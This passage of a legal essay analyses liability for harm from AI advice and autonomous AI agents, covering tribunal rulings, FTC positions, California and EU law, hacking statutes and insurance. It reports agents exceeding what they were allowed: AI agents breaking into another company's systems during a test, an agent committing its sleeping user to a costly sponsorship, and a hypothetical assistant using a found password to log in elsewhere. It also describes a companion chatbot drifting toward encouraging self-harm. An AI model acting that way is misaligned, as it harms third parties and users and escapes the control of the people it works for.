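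The stories also differ from the payment example because hacking a bank is an obvious crime, while paying a forged invoice is a mistake. The participants only read about the events and had nothing at stake. None of the five experiments included a clerk who approved the action or a company that had given the AI access to the bank, so they don't show how people would judge the deployer.

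## How the law treats harmful advice and harmful actions

Courts and tribunals began deciding who pays for losses caused by AI systems when most of these systems only answered questions. Their early decisions give little support to the idea that a company escapes liability because somebody else made the final choice.

### Liability for advice

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto because his grandmother had died. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could book straight away and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. He bought the tickets, but the airline refused to refund the difference because it did not grant the fare after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

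In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. In such a claim, a person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and carelessly gave them false information, and that they suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

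The chatbot only gave advice. Moffatt was a human intermediary, because he decided to buy the tickets, had time to think, and could have followed the link. The airline still had to pay, because the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. The ruling does not bind other courts, but the tribunal reached it by applying an ordinary rule about careless statements, without a new theory of AI.

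Courts may have less sympathy for professionals who rely on AI advice. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had kept defending the citations after others questioned whether the decisions existed. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares this situation to a doctor relying on a radiologist. The doctor has to question advice that looks wrong, but responsibility shifts back to a radiologist who presented a guess as a finding.

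The clerk in design A of the payment assistant falls somewhere between Moffatt and the lawyers, because checking invoices is the clerk's job but the clerk cannot check a "verified" label that comes without a reason. The assistant's seller would have a better defence if the assistant displayed both account numbers and advised the clerk to phone the supplier.

Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's answers in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

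The states also allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Because this part of the claim concerns the company's own statements to its customers, the states avoid some of the difficulty of showing that an answer, rather than the reader's decision, caused a particular harm.

### When a professional can review the reasons

American law on medical software makes the reader's ability to check advice an explicit condition. Since 2016, some programs that help doctors make decisions have not counted as medical devices, so their makers do not need the approval of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A program has to meet four conditions:

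- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the program.

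A program that suggests an antibiotic could qualify if it showed the doctor the guideline it used and the allergies in the patient's record. A pump that changes a patient's dose by itself could not qualify, because it controls treatment instead of making a recommendation to a professional.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. In the 2022 version, the agency expected a program to offer a list of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. It still excludes programs for urgent decisions, because a doctor would not have time to review the reasons for a recommendation.

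Time and information are also two of the criteria for a human intermediary. However, the fourth condition concerns what the maker intends the program to do, so a program does not lose its exemption merely because a tired doctor accepts every suggestion.

The exemption is also limited to regulation, so an injured patient may still sue. For prescription drugs, American courts often hold that a manufacturer fulfils its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctors. Yao suggests a similar rule for AI systems sold to professionals, provided the system discloses its sources, uncertainty and limits of use. Without these disclosures, the professional has no basis for independent judgement, so the developer should not be able to rely on that judgement.

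### Two positions of one regulator

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices under Section 5 of its founding act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has taken two positions on AI that appear to conflict.

The first concerned Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing tool with more than 40 functions. One wrote customer reviews from a few keywords and added details the user had not supplied. In September 2024, the FTC accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the case and explained why in a dissent (Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

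He gave three main reasons. The tool had lawful uses, since an honest customer could use it to write a first draft and then correct the mistakes. The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of anyone using it to deceive. The complaint also did not identify any review that anyone had published. He argued that under the FTC's theory, the makers of pencils and word processors would also be breaking the law. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in December 2025, after Ferguson became chairman, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

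Ferguson stated his second position at a Reuters event on 25 September, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026. He objected to language that treats agents like people, because companies could use it to avoid liability for outcomes they had caused. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan calls this the Trump administration's clearest message so far on liability for agents. The FTC has also opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR.

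The difference might depend on whether a person had to act before the AI's output could cause harm. A Rytr customer had to copy and post a review before it could deceive anyone, while nobody at OpenAI had to approve the break-in. Actual injury might also explain the difference, because the Rytr complaint named no victim, while Hugging Face was a victim of the break-in. The two cases differ in both respects, so the table adds two hypothetical versions of the Rytr case.

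| Case | A person decides before the harm | Actual harm | Who uses the tool | Is the AI company liable on Ferguson's reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rytr, as the FTC described it | Yes | None alleged | A customer | No |
| A customer posts fake reviews and Rytr has no reason to know | Yes | Yes | A customer | No |
| The same, but Rytr knows | Yes | Yes | A customer | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No | Yes | OpenAI itself | Probably |

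Under Ferguson's dissent, Rytr would still not be liable in the second case, despite the injury, because a supplier must know or have reason to know about the deception. In the third case, Rytr is liable even though a person posts the reviews. Ferguson cites a clockmaker that let another firm use its trademark and did nothing when it knew the firm was misleading buyers. So neither explanation is enough on its own.

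The two positions are more consistent if responsibility falls on whoever uses the tool. Rytr supplied a tool to others, while OpenAI was running its own agents. Ferguson's remark about tools also places responsibility on the person who gives the instruction, who in the Rytr case would be the customer.

One of his reasons still depends on the intermediary. Suppose Rytr sold an agent that wrote and posted reviews when a shop owner asked it to "improve our ratings". The owner would no longer see a draft, so Rytr could not argue that honest users would correct invented details. If the agent routinely invented details, it would also be easier to prove that Rytr knew, because Rytr would have designed the agent to publish them.

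Injury seems to explain the timing better than the legal theory. Zweifel-Keegan describes Ferguson as reluctant to apply consumer law to AI before anyone has shown direct harm. But the FTC doesn't have to wait for harm. Ferguson's own dissent accepts that it need not prove that a particular consumer was deceived, and the act also covers unfair practices that are merely likely to cause substantial injury. (Zweifel-Keegan attributes an argument about injury to Ferguson's dissent, but Ferguson left that subject to his colleague Melissa Holyoak, whose separate dissent he joined.)

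For design C, this reasoning points first to the company that runs the assistant. The developer would be closer to Rytr's position, and its liability would depend on what it knew and what it told its customers.

### California's rule on autonomy

California's AB 316, a law in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

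The law removes only this defence. The person suing must still prove the rest of the claim, and the defendant may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else. If a supplier sued the company in design C over a late payment, the company could not use the assistant's independence as an excuse, but it could present evidence that the developer had concealed a weakness.

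AB 316 applies to both advice and action, but it probably matters more for action. When a chatbot gives harmful advice, its seller can often argue that the reader chose to follow it, so the seller has less need to argue that the AI acted autonomously. The seller has more reason to make that argument when no one made such a choice before the harm occurred.

A developer may recover part of the excuse by arguing that nobody can predict what a language model will do with a particular invoice. Courts would then have to decide how precisely a defendant must foresee the harm. Yao discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior that courts treat AI failures as foreseeable in general, even if no one could foresee the specific failure. He accepts that this can establish a duty to take care, but doubts that it can divide the fault between a developer, a deployer and a user. The proposal would at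 least prevent the developer in this example from using ordinary unreliability as a defence.

### Defective software in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets injured people claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. They must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused their damage. The directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run on a remote server. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

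Advice is harder to fit into these rules. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the older directive, a reader had followed an Austrian newspaper's health tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when the author had meant minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

A chatbot that gave the same tip would fall between the two categories, because the program is a product but its answer looks like information. A court could follow the newspaper case, or treat a program that produces dangerous answers as defective software. This problem doesn't arise when an agent deletes someone's family photographs, because an operation the software performs causes the damage.

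Under the directive, if a hacker exploits a security flaw in the agent and makes it delete the photographs, the hacker's part does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, though the manufacturer can try to recover the money from the hacker. The victim's own carelessness may reduce the claim, as it could for a programmer who pasted a chatbot's script into a terminal without reading it.

A court may presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but would have excessive difficulty proving it. Without this rule, technical complexity could make such claims hopeless, since few people can examine a language model. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also takes on a manufacturer's liability for it, so a deployer that turns a general model into a different product could become liable in this way.

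None of this would recover the 18,400 euros in the payment example. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property and data they use only for work are excluded. Money sent to a fraudster is not covered, whether or not a clerk was involved.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The new rules cover products that reach the market after that date, and the old rules still cover earlier ones. In December 2025, Germany's government approved a draft law that still needed parliament's approval. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. For a while, the same faulty agent could therefore lead to different legal outcomes in neighbouring countries.

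### Hacking without a hacker

Criminal law can be harder to apply to an AI system's actions than to its advice. If a thief asks a chatbot how to break into a company's server and follows the instructions, a prosecutor can charge the thief, who intended the break-in. But if an AI agent breaks in by itself while doing a harmless task, there may be nobody who intended it. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, says the weakness of hacking law is that it assumes human intent.

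The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic directed or suggested the break-ins by their agents. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the act as it stands.

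Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that the reports on the Hugging Face incident would read like an indictment with a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". But he also said that hacking laws may fail in such cases because Congress wrote their intent requirement for human offenders.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks that repeated incidents weaken this defence. The first company to have such an incident could say that it did not know what its agents might do, but after several incidents no company can. This is a good argument that the next company is careless, or perhaps reckless, but a weaker one that it intended a particular break-in. Similarly, a bank that knows some of its customers will commit fraud does not intend any one fraud. The argument for intent would be much stronger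 against a company that saw its agents inside somebody else's server and let them continue.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a prosecution would succeed. In Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he says a company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That is a demanding standard for recklessness, and a company that had merely skimped on its test environment would probably not meet it.

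The payment assistant could cause the same difficulty if it found a supplier's password in an old email and used it to log in to the supplier's system and confirm an account number. A clerk who knowingly did this could face prosecution. If the assistant did it without instruction, a prosecutor would need to find a person at the company who knew about the login and intended it.

Victims and regulators have other options. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order that keeps OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, and is not asking for money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Ohm also mentioned claims for negligence and defective products, and laws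 against unfair business practices.

Consumer law has gaps too. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, according to MLex (2026), but some observers doubt that it applies to an accident in an internal test of a product that nobody could buy. Such a test may also have no deployer or outside user, which leaves little doubt about which company ran the agents.

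Members of Congress have proposed several ways to close the gap:

- Senator Josh Hawley wants to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and to clarify that criminal hacking penalties cover AI companies and people who use agents to commit crimes, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and Senator Chris Murphy call their bill the AI Agent Accountability Act.
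- Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, under which third parties could bring lawsuits against AI developers more easily, as reported by Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

Ohm's own proposals go further. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue both developers and deployers under the hacking act. Ohm also told the senators that strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, should apply when an agent's cyberattack seriously injures or kills someone or damages critical infrastructure.

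Strict liability would remove the question of intent, since a victim would only have to show that the agent caused the harm. It would also make a careful developer pay for an accident that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. Making the developer pay is easier to defend for deaths and power cuts than for every lost file, which may be why Ohm limits strict liability to serious harm, a limit that would exclude a forged invoice.

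### Yao's framework and design C

Yao's *Acting with AI* (June 2026) tries to decide such cases with existing American law on people who work together. It borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who analyses shared activity in terms of plans that fit together. Yao uses this idea to find the step at which an AI agent departed from what its user had authorised. He doesn't claim that the agent shares a plan with the user as a colleague would.

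He distinguishes three kinds of interaction. In pure tool use, a person controls each step, and ordinary product law applies. In collaborative planning, either the person sets the goal and the AI chooses the means, or the AI recommends actions and the person carries them out. In autonomous drift, the AI pursues something that no longer serves the person's goal.

These categories do not match the distinction between advice and action. One of Yao's examples of drift is a chatbot companion that gradually begins to encourage a vulnerable user to harm themselves. Although the companion only produces text, Yao would hold its developer strictly liable for a defective design. He asks whether the AI kept to the user's goal, whereas the test for a human intermediary depends on what the user could still decide.

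To classify a harmful step, a court would ask four questions about the record of the agent's instructions, tool calls and approvals. For the forged invoice in design C, they have fairly clear answers:

| Question | Answer for design C |
|---|---|
| Did a person set an overall goal? | Yes, to pay this week's invoices |
| Do the agent's steps connect that goal to the harmful step? | Yes, the assistant read the invoice, accepted it and ordered the payment |
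| Was the step within the agent's permissions? | Yes, the company let it pay new accounts |
| Did it take a high-risk step without confirmation? | Yes, the money may be impossible to recover and the real supplier goes unpaid |

Design C is therefore a case of collaborative planning in which the person sets the goal. Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. A homeowner who hires a roofer is generally not liable if the roofer carelessly drops a tile on a passer-by, because the roofer chose how to do the work. By analogy, responsibility for the agent's methods should fall on the developer or deployer that gave it too much freedom.

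Yao's closest real example involves Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that a general request for access did not authorise the sponsorship, and that whoever supplied the agent may be liable if it had no spending cap or confirmation step.

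The company in design C has a weaker excuse than Heyneman because it wanted the assistant to make payments. The assistant used an authorised method but got the account wrong. The contractor analogy doesn't help the company, which is both the user and the deployer, because it only moves responsibility from one of those roles to the other. The analogy would help an employee who only asked for the week's invoices to be paid.

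The analogy is also weak because nobody can sue the assistant. The rule that protects the homeowner makes sense partly because the injured passer-by can sue the roofer for the careless work. Yao makes the developer or deployer responsible in the assistant's place, which may be right, but the assistant's resemblance to a contractor is not enough to justify it.

Yao derives a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers from these cases. Under this standard, an agent should get confirmation before high-risk actions, show its sources and uncertainty, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A court can check for these features without judging whether a model's output was reasonable.

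If taken literally, the confirmation rule would turn design C into design B and bring back the clerk's hurried approvals. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to confirmation prompts and that researchers still have to test the standard. He also lets a user waive confirmation if the waiver is informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. A waiver with a daily limit on payments to new accounts would meet those conditions better than one that gives unlimited access to the bank.

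The record is also useful to a clerk. If it shows not just the approval but also the form as the clerk saw it and how long the clerk had to decide, a court can see whether the clerk had a real choice. The company or the developer usually controls this record, so Yao wants courts to draw conclusions against a defendant whose records are missing or selective.

### Contracts and insurance

A contract can shift a loss from one party to another before any court considers fault. Software suppliers often limit their liability to the fees a customer has paid over the previous year. If the company in design C pays 6,000 euros a year for the assistant and its contract has such a limit, it can recover at most 6,000 of the 18,400 euros from the developer. A large bank might negotiate a higher limit, but a small company probably could not.

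The limit does not bind the supplier, who never agreed to it. In general, a company that pays the wrong account still owes the supplier the money. American courts sometimes make an exception if the supplier could more easily have prevented the fraud. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker used a car dealer's email account to send false bank details to a buyer, who paid the hacker about $736,000. An appeals court sent the case back for a trial on whether the dealer or the buyer had been better placed to prevent the loss. This test can apply whether a clerk or a program sends the money, though a company that had removed its only safeguard would find it harder to blame the supplier. Under the EU's directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

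The bank may offer some protection. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account number before a customer authorises a transfer, and warn the customer if it does not. Business customers may opt out when they submit payments in batches. A company that ran design C would be unwise to opt out, or to let the assistant dismiss the warning, because it would generally bear the loss if it paid despite a mismatch.

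Whether a person acted between the computer and the loss may matter more for insurance than for liability. Many American computer-fraud policies cover only losses that result "directly" from the use of a computer. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), an oil company's employees changed a supplier's bank details after a fraudulent phone call and email, and paid the supplier's real invoices into the fraudster's account. An appeals court held that the policy did not cover the loss, because the email was only incidental to payments the company had authorised. In *American Tooling Center v. Travelers* (2018), another appeals court held that a similar policy covered a manufacturer that had paid about $834,000 to a fraudster posing as its supplier, even though employees had taken several steps between the email and the payments.

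Design C would remove those employees from the chain, so the company could more easily argue that the loss came directly from a computer. But the insurer could reply that nobody had broken into the computer and that the assistant had made an authorised payment. A policy written for cases where someone deceives a clerk may not cover a deceived program, so the company would need to ask whether it does before changing the design.

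Insurers have begun to treat AI as a separate risk. Some general policies now exclude harm from generative AI. Yao notes that the insurer HSB introduced AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. He suggests that insurers could charge less for agents that ask for confirmation, stay within their permissions and keep good records. A company that paid the same premium regardless would have less reason to take precautions such as phoning suppliers about new accounts.
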